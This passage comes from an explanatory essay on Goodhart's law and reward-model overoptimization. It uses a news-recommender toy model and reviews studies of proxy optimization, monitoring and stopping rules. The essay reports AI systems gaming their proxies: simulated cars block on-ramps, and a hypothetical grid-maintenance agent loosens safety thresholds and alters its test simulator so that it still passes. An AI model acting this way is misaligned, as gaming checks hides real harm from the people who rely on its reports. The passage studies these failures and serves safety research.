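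Hammitt also doubts that anyone can establish objectively whether a person's marginal utility of income falls at all, because choices reveal only how a person ranks outcomes. Layard and colleagues use happiness ratings instead of choices, partly because estimates of ρ from choices under risk range from 0 to 10 or more, but they have to assume that people use the happiness scale evenly. In an older experiment, people who rated the lengths of noises from 1 to 7 rated the longer ones too close together, though their ratings were roughly proportional to length when the scale had no upper end. In a German survey that questioned the same people every year, Layard and colleagues found that answers fluctuated less near the top of the happiness scale, which suggests some compression there too. Their correction, which assumes that true happiness fluctuates equally at every level, lowered their estimate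 of ρ only to 1.24.

Hammitt's doubt affects the claim of mounting harm but not the turning point, which depends only on how people rank states. He accepts that choices can in principle reveal a person's indifference curves. These curves would be the most useful evidence here, because they would show how many clickable articles readers would give up for one more diverse article, and whether that number grows as diverse articles become scarce.

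*Diminishing Returns to Income Companionship* addresses this question more directly than the income surveys do. It names three ultimate goods, subjective well-being, human development and justice, and argues that each gets its value from its scarcity relative to the other two. It also argues that companionship, like income, has diminishing marginal utility. But it draws the three goods from philosophical and intuitive sources, so it develops Armstrong's intuition more than it tests it.

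### Losses that hurt less and less

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually the way things are now. According to Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), the value people attach to outcomes is normally concave for gains but commonly convex for losses. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observe that the difference between losing $100 and losing $200 seems larger than a $100 difference between two much bigger losses. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that, on average, sensitivity to outcomes diminishes as the theory describes.

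This is a serious problem for the argument, because the omitted attribute is the one that people lose. If utility is convex in diversity, losing the first article hurts most and losing the last hardly matters, which is the opposite of Jevons's pattern, where each loss hurts more than the one before.

People also weigh losses more heavily than gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues put the average ratio at 1.955, from 607 estimates. That is a separate matter from convexity, but it affects the direction in which true utility moves. Suppose that readers take the starting feed, with 20 clickable and 80 diverse articles, as their reference point. They value a gain of t clickable articles at √t and a loss of t diverse ones at −2√t. The last column shows readers for whom clickable articles count three times as much:

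| Swaps made | Value of clicks gained | Value of diversity lost | Change in true utility | Change if clicks count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 20 | 4.47 | −8.94 | −4.47 | +4.47 |
| 40 | 6.32 | −12.65 | −6.32 | +6.32 |
| 80 | 8.94 | −17.89 | −8.94 | +8.94 |

Neither column has a turning point. The marginal value of a click falls as the recommender adds more, but the marginal harm from losing diversity falls at the same rate, so whichever is larger at the first swap is still larger at the last. As in a linear world, the designer can tell from the first swap whether the rest will raise or lower true utility.

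Convex losses remove the guarantee of a turning point, but one can still occur if gains flatten out faster than losses. Suppose the readers in the last column value the loss of t diverse articles at −2t^0.6, which is still convex but closer to a straight line. True utility then rises for about 9 swaps, returns to its starting level at about 58, and ends 0.9 below it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to true utility. Prospect theory is mainly a theory of choice, and Layard and colleagues cite Kahneman's observation that when people make decisions, their forecasts of utility are often inaccurate. Readers might choose as if the last few diverse articles hardly mattered and then miss them badly. The reference point can also move. If readers got used to each day's feed before the recommender made another swap, every swap would feel like the first, and the harm would grow in proportion to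 the number of swaps instead of tapering off.

### Thresholds

Some goods are worth little until there is enough of them. Half a bridge is no use to people who need to cross a river, and a later hour with a close friend may be more enjoyable than the first. In such cases, marginal utility increases over part of the range, even if it diminishes later.

Suppose readers notice diversity only if the feed has at least 30 diverse articles, and noticing it is worth 4 to them. Clicks are still worth √x. True utility rises from 8.47 at the start to 12.37 at 70 clickable and 30 diverse articles. The next swap lowers it to 8.43, after which it climbs again to 10. The threshold moves the turning point from 50 to 70 clickable articles and makes the decline sudden instead of gradual. Readers' satisfaction can't be used to predict the drop, because losing diverse articles doesn't affect them until fewer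 than 30 remain.

Readers here end up better off than at the start, despite losing all the diversity. If noticing diversity were worth 10, their utility would start at 14.47 and still end at 10. So omitting an attribute with a threshold from the proxy can cause severe harm, though not because each unit lost matters more than the one before.

### Counting good lives

Some ethical views are deliberately linear in wellbeing. In Hammitt's account, a utilitarian measures social welfare by adding up everyone's wellbeing, so any two distributions with the same total are equally good. A prioritarian applies a concave function to each person's wellbeing before adding, which gives more weight to gains for the badly off.

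Pushing an incomplete proxy doesn't always make true utility rise and then fall. Suppose a total utilitarian counts good lives in two regions, and each life needs the same amount of a shared resource in either region. Optimizing a proxy that includes only the lives in one region would eventually empty the other, but the total number of good lives would stay the same. If lives in the included region needed slightly more of the resource, the total would fall steadily from the first transfer.

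But a view can be linear in wellbeing without being linear in the things that produce wellbeing. If two people share 100 units of a resource and each person's wellbeing is the square root of what they get, a utilitarian's total is √x + √y, as in the running example. Optimizing a proxy that counts only the first person's wellbeing raises the total until each has 50 units and then lowers it. A linear view avoids overoptimization only if each extra unit of resource also produces the same amount of what the view values.

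Armstrong's post *The reverse Goodhart problem* uses the same contrast to argue that the usual pattern isn't generic. Suppose a total utilitarian's true utility is W, now at 100, and the proxy is a cautious, concave version of it, 20√W − 100, which has the same value and slope there. If optimization raises W to 400, the proxy reaches only 300, so the world improves by more than the proxy indicates. He concludes that people who expect Goodhart problems must know something special about human values and the proxies for them. That seems right, although this proxy never conflicts with true utility because it leaves nothing out. For subset proxies, they would have to know that the omitted attributes matter and become scarce enough to outweigh the gains.

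### Do valued things come apart?

Even if values are concave, true utility eventually falls only if raising the proxy reduces the attributes it omits. The AI researcher Sam Marks accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 but denies that a real system can vary each attribute freely, subject only to limited resources, as their model assumes. Many of the things people value are correlated across the states of the world that are easy to reach, so it is hard to raise one without raising another. The more attributes the proxy covers, the harder it is to raise them all without also raising one it omits. One reason is that a system chooses actions, not states, and each action affects many attributes at once.

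A version of the news app shows why this matters. Suppose the recommender can choose publishers but not individual articles, and every publisher supplies a mixture. To get the most clicks, it fills the feed from the publisher with the largest share of clickable articles:

| Clickable share of the most clickable publisher | Final feed (x, y) | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60, 40 | 14.07 |
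| 80% | 80, 20 | 13.42 |
| 90% | 90, 10 | 12.65 |
| 100%, or free choice of articles | 100, 0 | 10 |

Readers' tastes and the proxy are the same in every row. With the 60% publisher, the recommender passes the turning point but cannot go far beyond it, so maximizing clicks leaves readers better off than they were at the start (13.42). The limit on its choices keeps diversity above a minimum, and greater capability lowers that minimum. This connects Marks's objection to Theorem 2, which guarantees harm only when the minimum is low enough.

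Marks's claim is broader than this example, in which clickable and diverse articles still compete for places. If the recommender could get more clicks only by choosing better-written articles of both kinds, diversity would not fall. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong makes a similar point about what he calls gains from trade. When pursuing one reward also earns some of another, mistakes about which reward is right do less damage. He adds that pursuing one reward can also actively reduce the other, which makes mistakes worse than simple competition for resources would.

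### A race between capability and value learning

Marks builds on the correlation objection by comparing a proxy's error with the margin of error within which the proxy still leads a system to do roughly what people want. This margin shrinks as systems become more capable, because they get better at separating valued things from one another. But systems may also learn their proxies from people, and as they get better at this, the error shrinks too. The outcome is safe if the error stays within the margin. If the margin shrinks faster and falls below the error, systems destroy much of what people value. Other safety work, such as penalizing a system for large side effects, could widen the margin.

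Marks doesn't predict the outcome, which depends on how narrow the margin is at each level, whether value learning keeps improving with scale, and whether people can still judge how well a system has completed a task. He suggests that existing markets offer some evidence about the margin. The market for air conditioners optimizes for profits, customer ratings and professional reviews. If it already produces machines that differ greatly from what buyers would really want, the margin may be narrow even for a fairly weak optimizer.

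The picture is informal, because Marks doesn't define a measure of error. In the news app example, one possible measure is the weight w that the proxy √x + w√y gives to diversity, whose true weight is 1. Suppose an outcome is safe if readers end up no worse off than at the start. As long as no publisher is more than 80% clickable, any weight is safe, including zero. Once a publisher goes beyond 80%, w must be at least 0.5, and 0.5 is still enough when the recommender can choose every article. So the margin for error narrows in one jump and then stays constant, and a designer who saw no harm from a zero weight at 79% might have no warning. With more attributes, there could be a new jump whenever a system became able to separate another attribute from the proxy.

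### Assuming the trade-offs, and seeing them appear

A commenter on Marks's argument went further, complaining that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had worked backwards by choosing a setting in which Goodhart's law was bound to cause trouble, instead of choosing a realistic setting and asking whether it did. In their model, utility and cost both increase with every attribute, so conflict is built in, and the commenter thought this premise was false more often than not. The commenter considered the model a useful metaphor and a sound answer to a hypothetical question, but thought it had little power to predict what happens in reality. Neth is more sympathetic, but also calls the model "only a proxy for the phenomenon" and lists uncertainty and strategic interaction among the things it leaves out.

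The complaint is fair about the limits of the theorems. They assume that trade-offs are unavoidable, so anyone who applies them to a particular system has to show that this is true of it. But that doesn't mean trade-offs are rare. The commenter didn't count cases, and two attributes that rise together under ordinary conditions may still conflict when a system pushes one of them much further.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if it rises and falls with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary way of behaving leads to. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is to keep everyone's total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. Under typical driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to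 maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

This is a clear case of a system sacrificing something that had previously improved along with its proxy, but it doesn't depend on diminishing marginal utility, because every minute counts equally toward total commuting time. The damage is so large because the wait on a ramp can grow without limit, as the company's borrowing could.

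Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown in four other simulations. The table gives the true reward in each, where higher is better and the units differ between rows:

| Simulation | Ordinary behavior | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
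| Chatbot trained by RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The pandemic simulation is the most like the news app, because its proxy omits the political damage some decisions cause. These results show that existing training methods can break a correlation that held under ordinary behavior. They don't show how often this happens, because earlier researchers had already used the first three simulations as examples of reward hacking.

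Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation under ordinary behavior, and let G be the improvement in the proxy, measured in standard deviations. If the trained system never enters a situation that ordinary behavior never reaches, the improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the situations that the system gets into differ from the ordinary ones. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward must have improved by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

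This puts Marks's objection and the reply to it in a single expression. A correlated proxy is a reliable guide near ordinary behavior, but the guarantee weakens as optimization leads to less familiar situations. The correlation alone doesn't determine what happens there, because proxies with the same correlation to the true reward can diverge from it in different places. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) therefore train agents to do as well as possible under the worst proxy that a given correlation allows. In their experiments, these agents had better worst-case results than agents trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which relies on a single fixed proxy.

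## Do the rise-and-fall curves of trained AI systems come from this mechanism?

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, the quality of its responses often rises and then falls, as true utility does in the running example. But several other causes produce the same curve, and most of the evidence from language models points to errors in the learned reward.

### A curve measured without people

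Measuring true utility directly is expensive because people have to judge many responses at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. Finally, they optimized responses for each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

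They did this with two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured optimization pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized responses and the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0 for a single response, about 1.9 for 100 and about 2.4 for 1,000.

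With the original model's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the initial climb and β governs how quickly it gives way to a fall. The peak is where the slope is zero:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
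| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to the starting level | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

With best-of-n, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak. With reinforcement learning, it does so at about 2.7 times the distance. Doubling the distance in best-of-n takes far more than twice as many samples. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 samples and return to its starting level at about 24 million.

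Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. They also found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

Both formulas are concave in d, but d is a distance between two sets of responses, not an amount of something people value. We also can't infer the cause from a good fit. If d stands for the number of swaps in the running example, a formula of the best-of-n kind matches true utility to within 0.03 for the first 60 swaps. It becomes very inaccurate only when diversity is nearly gone.

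The gold score is also an average over responses, so it is linear in how often the model gives each response. Diminishing marginal utility could therefore affect the curve only through how the gold model scores a single response. For example, adding detail to a response of limited length might leave less room for clarity, and each further loss of clarity might lower the gold score by more than the last.

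### Mistakes about unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues considered whether random errors in the proxy could explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold score then rises with the proxy score at the rate

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

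This is always positive, so noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it.

They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a proxy that doesn't count the harm of excessive length leaves out something relevant. The comparison is reasonable, but length itself can turn from useful to harmful without anything else becoming scarcer, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of every attribute is better.

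One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. Still, the tornado answer looks more like an error in the proxy than a tradeoff between two good qualities.

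A small version of the news app shows that such mistakes are enough to produce a rise and fall. Suppose the recommender has one place to fill. It draws n articles at random and shows the one that its click predictor ranks highest. An article's value to readers equals its position in the predictor's ranking of all articles, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 5% have misleading headlines and are worth nothing. In the last column, the top 1% are excellent after all and worth 1:

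| Articles drawn | Chance that the choice is in the top 5% | Average value | Average value if the top 1% are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.64 |

With only one place, clicks and diversity don't compete, and nothing has diminishing value. Average value first rises because the predictor is right about most articles, then falls because a larger draw is more likely to include one of the articles it gets wrong.

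In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) did much the same with 60,000 real responses to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. True reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

They list four possible shapes for the curve: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. They also state a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n sampling. The last column of the table is a counterexample, because average value rises, falls and rises again. If the theorem were right, the sampling method alone would rule out a second change of direction. Because the theorem is wrong, we can learn something about the rewards from a single peak, but not whether they involve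 diminishing marginal utility.

Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random but favors those with higher proxy scores. True reward stops rising when its covariance with the proxy's ranking reaches zero, meaning the two no longer rise together on average. This condition holds at the turning point whatever the cause, so observing it doesn't favor one explanation over another.

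An imperfect proxy does not necessarily make true utility fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overstates the true reward by the same amount for every response, it still ranks the responses correctly.

### Recent experiments

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, varying M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached rose with M, but with rapidly diminishing returns, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using log M without the square root did almost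 as well, at 99.0%.

We would expect this if the proxy's errors come from too little data. It doesn't rule out omission, since a poorly trained proxy may fail to pick up an attribute that the gold model counts. However, the theory that led Aouad and colleagues to this formula involves no attributes. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and the number of comparisons limits how well anyone can tell which responses are best.

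One step in their proof also helps to explain when a fall can occur. Suppose each response's proxy score equals its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. Then the expected gold reward of the optimizer's choice equals its expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other. In their model, gold reward can therefore fall on average only if the proxy overrates the responses it scores highly. Faulty learning and omitted attributes can both cause such overrating.

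Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested the role of unfamiliar responses more directly. They used best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with known answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts these features badly, the response is probably unfamiliar, so they lowered its score by an amount based on the prediction error.

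| Test | Reward model: peak accuracy | Reward model: 512 samples | With penalty: peak accuracy | With penalty: 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (general reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall. A similar penalty based on a randomly initialized network worked much less well, with 74.9% accuracy at 512 samples, compared with 81.0% for the first penalty at the same strength. The penalty's success seems to depend on measuring whether a response is unfamiliar in ways that the reward model's own features capture.

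The penalty would also protect an omitted attribute, because it favors responses that resemble ordinary ones in every respect. The scoring is stronger evidence against diminishing marginal utility as the cause. Accuracy rose and then fell even though each answer is either right or wrong and every correct answer counts equally, however few there are.

The way developers train a reward model also affects how soon it fails. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one proxy learned to predict only an expert model's numerical scores, while another also learned from the expert's written feedback. Reinforcement learning overoptimized the numerical proxy within 200 steps, and did so again each time the researchers updated it. The proxy that also learned from written feedback was much more robust. Both proxies learned from the same expert, so the difference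 came from how well they had learned its judgments.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse. Excessive length is a well-known fault of trained models, so this is some evidence that the fall doesn't come only from neglecting brevity.

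These experiments mostly optimized small models or sampled from them, and their results don't tell us where the most capable current systems would turn.

### Errors with heavy tails

Noise can reverse the improvement if the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors, though rare, are far more likely than under a normal distribution. Very high proxy scores then come mostly from large errors rather than good responses.

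Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error. The table compares a normal error of the same size with a heavy-tailed Cauchy error:

| Proxy score | Average true quality, normal error | Average true quality, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
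| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |

With the Cauchy error, a response that scores 10 is on average only slightly better than one chosen at random. As Khalaf and colleagues note, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that heavy-tailed errors can make RLHF fail even when developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

If the errors are independent of quality, however, true quality falls back to its original average but not below it. A system that ends up worse than it began needs another explanation, such as a proxy that favors bad responses or a trade-off like the one in the news app.

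### A path that bends at a boundary

A learned reward isn't necessary either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues studied small simulated environments, including grids, a path beside a cliff, branching trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure.

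In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases the researchers tested, true reward ended below its peak. This measure would also count a case in which true reward fell from the start, though they argue that it almost always rises at first when the proxy and true rewards point in broadly similar directions. The researchers generated the rewards randomly and chose the range of settings, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often real systems overoptimize.

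Their geometric explanation describes a system's behavior by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a fixed reward, so it is linear in them. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest travels in a straight line until it reaches a face, then along that face while the proxy keeps rising.

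True reward rises along the first stretch if the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction. When the path bends at the face, its angle to the true reward's direction may exceed 90°, in which case true reward falls.

A feed with three kinds of article has this geometry. Suppose clickable articles score 1 on the proxy, diverse ones 0.8 and dull ones 0, while their true values are 0.8, 1 and 0. The feed starts with equal shares of each. The direction that raises the proxy fastest replaces every three dull articles with two clickable ones and one diverse one. When the dull articles run out, the recommender can only replace diverse articles with clickable ones:

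| Clickable | Diverse | Dull | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The path runs at about 22° to the direction of true utility at first, and at about 101° after the bend. A diverse article is worth 1 throughout. True utility falls because no dull articles are left to give up, just as it fell when the half-empty feed ran out of empty places.

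With many faces, the path can bend many times, and true reward may start to rise again after some bends. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each bend, and argue that this makes a fall in true reward increasingly likely. The diminishing returns in their account therefore apply to the optimizer's progress on the proxy, not to anything people value.

### A more capable system with the same objective

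True utility can also rise and then fall when developers give the same objective to increasingly capable systems. The theorems by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy described earlier concern this possibility. Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with an objective that rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests.

An agent that acts at random probably does little damage, because even getting a software change accepted takes considerable skill. A highly capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. It could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Its score on the objective would improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew.

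The danger comes from competence, so limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can make it both safe and valuable, as in Goldilocks' Law. Marklund and colleagues present a theory without experiments, and it doesn't rely on any attribute becoming scarce. But the grid example could also involve scarcity, if the safety margin shrinks and each further reduction is more dangerous than the last.

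Gao and colleagues' results test this idea only weakly. They compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### What would identify diminishing marginal utility

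To show that a fall comes from the mechanism in the running example, an experiment would have to measure the amount of an omitted attribute and the value of adding a little of it back. The amount should decrease as the proxy rises, and the value of adding some back should increase as the attribute becomes scarcer. In the news app, one extra diverse article would be worth 0.056 at the start and 0.414 when only one remains.

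| Cause of the fall | Amount of the omitted attribute | Value of adding one unit back |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing marginal utility | Falls | Rises |
| Linear reward and a boundary | Falls | Stays the same |
| Error in a learned reward | May not change | Need not change |

None of these studies measures both. *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes close to the first measurement. It trained a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning and tested it at three early stages. The proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% and then 33%. By the end of training, the model was citing more sources and using more legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. However, the three early tests don't show an initial rise in accuracy, and accuracy again counts every correct answer equally, so it can't show whether each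 further loss mattered more.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that optimization pushes a model toward changes that its evaluator cannot detect. This resembles Theorem 1, in which the optimizer uses up whatever the proxy ignores, but the survey's proposal could be true whether or not those losses become more harmful as they accumulate.

Researchers could make the second measurement by editing responses from several stages of training. Suppose a model's explanations gradually lose their caveats as it learns to sound confident. Researchers could restore one important caveat to a response from each stage, leave the rest unchanged, and ask judges how much the edit improves the response. A larger improvement at later stages would support the mechanism.

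The edits would also need a control for confidence, since caveats might become more valuable only because confidence has grown, just as diversity becomes more valuable as clicks increase when utility is xy. Researchers would have to compare equally confident responses with different numbers of caveats. They could also measure judges' marginal rate of substitution by asking them to choose between one more caveat and a given increase in some other quality.

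Another experiment would separate omission from faulty learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxies received the whole response, so the designers had not withheld any attribute. Researchers could train two reward models on the same judgments, giving one the full response and the other only some of its attributes, and keep adding training data for both. If the fall disappeared with the full-response model but remained with the other, omission would be the likely cause. The editing experiment could then test whether the omitted attribute had become more valuable as it grew scarce.

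## Can optimization be stopped or redirected before the turning point?

A designer who wants to stop the news app's recommender at the turning point has to know when f′(x) − g′(y) changes sign. Here f′(x) is the value to readers of one more clickable article, and g′(y) is the value of one more diverse article. The click counter measures neither value, because it rises by one with every swap, both before and after the turning point at x = 50.

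Studying the click curve more closely would not help, because the same curve fits readers with very different tastes:

| Readers' true utility | Clicks gained per swap | Path of true utility from x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 1 | Turns at x = 50 |
| 2√x + √y | 1 | Turns at x = 80 |
| 0.6x + 0.4y | 1 | Rises all the way |
| 0.4x + 0.6y | 1 | Falls all the way |

The designer needs only enough evidence about diversity to tell which of two feeds readers prefer. Suppose readers' ratings of a feed vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer shows two groups feeds that differ by one swap. At x = 90, the difference in average rating reaches two standard errors with about 660 readers per group. At x = 60, where the two marginal utilities nearly cancel, each group needs about 34,000. The preferred feed is hardest to identify near the turning point, but choosing the wrong one there also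 loses the least utility.

Some monitoring methods for AI training also require the designer to measure true utility throughout. *Better Call Reward* proposes tracking the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window and treating a drop toward zero as a warning. In the running example, a window of 20 swaps gives a correlation of exactly zero at x = 60, when it covers the feeds from 40 to 60. The warning comes ten swaps after the turning point, when true utility has already fallen by 0.07.

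*EvalStop* (2026) compares ways of deciding when to stop RLHF runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were reward hacking and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut off 64.5% of the healthy runs. When a separate evaluation signal determined when to stop, 98.3% of the stopped runs were reward hacking, and only 1.5% of healthy runs were stopped.

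### Leaving the omitted attributes alone

A designer who cannot find the turning point might forbid the robot from sacrificing omitted attributes to raise the proxy. In Proposition 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy is true utility with those attributes fixed at those levels. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

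How much this achieves depends on what the proxy counts. In the running example, the feed is full and the recommender counts only clicks, so if it may not remove a diverse article, it cannot change the feed. True utility stays at 13.42, and readers miss the possible gain of 0.73. In the half-empty feed, the recommender fills the 30 empty places and stops exactly at the corner where true utility would have started to fall.

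The restriction helps most when the proxy counts several attributes. In the feed with 10 clickable articles, 60 diverse ones and 30 pieces of local news, a recommender with the proxy √x + √y removed all the local news and lowered true utility from 16.39 to 14.14. If it must keep the local news fixed, it ends with 35 clickable articles, 35 diverse ones and the same 30 pieces of local news. That feed has a true utility of 17.31, and the maximum possible is 17.32.

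To enforce the restriction, the designer has to detect changes in attributes the proxy omits, some of which nobody may have listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by penalizing an agent for its overall impact, such as making other states unreachable or other goals harder to achieve. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that these measures require observable states, which has limited them to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds.

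### Choosing a new proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a human who intervenes at regular intervals. Each time, the human sees everything that has happened so far and either switches the robot off or sends it a proxy, which may be new.

Checking alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful robot could do great harm within any interval, however short. The strategy with the best worst case is therefore still to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). In the news app, the recommender could delete all 80 diverse articles and add one clickable article before the first check. True utility would fall from 13.42 to 4.58 while the click count rose.

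Theorem 3 rules out such waste by requiring the robot to be efficient. If the proxy also includes the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy also raises true utility within some neighborhood of the current state.

In Proposition 4, the human repeats this step at each check, finding the J most sensitive attributes and building a new proxy from them. True utility keeps rising as long as the robot moves slowly enough to stay inside the safe neighborhood until the next check.

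That neighborhood shrinks as the turning point approaches. In the running example, the feeds better than the current one lie between x and its mirror image, 100 − x:

| Clickable articles at the check | Swaps before readers are back where they were |
|---|---|
| 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 45 | 10 |
| 48 | 4 |

A fixed interval that is safe at the start can therefore be too long later. To set the interval correctly, the designer has to know which marginal utility is larger and how quickly the marginal utilities change.

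The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which can happen well short of the best state. Suppose the proxy for the three-way feed can contain only one attribute. At 10, 60 and 30, clickable articles are the most sensitive, so the designer has the recommender count clicks. An efficient recommender may still take places from either of the other attributes:

| What the recommender gives up | Feed when the guarantee ends (x, y, z) | True utility |
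|---|---|---|
| Only local news | 20, 60, 20 | 16.69 |
| Only diverse articles | 30, 40, 30 | 17.28 |

In both feeds, readers' utility is equally sensitive to clickable articles and local news. Another clickable article would help readers if it replaced a diverse article and harm them if it replaced local news, and the designer cannot control which one it replaces. If the proxy could contain two attributes, the guarantee would last until all three sensitivities were equal, which happens at the best feed.

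### Three rounds with pairs

Proposition 5 combines re-choosing the proxy with the restriction on omitted attributes. At each check, the designer builds a proxy from the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot must leave everything else unchanged. The table applies this to the three-way feed, letting the recommender finish optimizing each proxy before the designer chooses the next:

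| Round | Proxy | Held fixed | Feed at the end (x, y, z) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10, 60, 30 | 16.385 |
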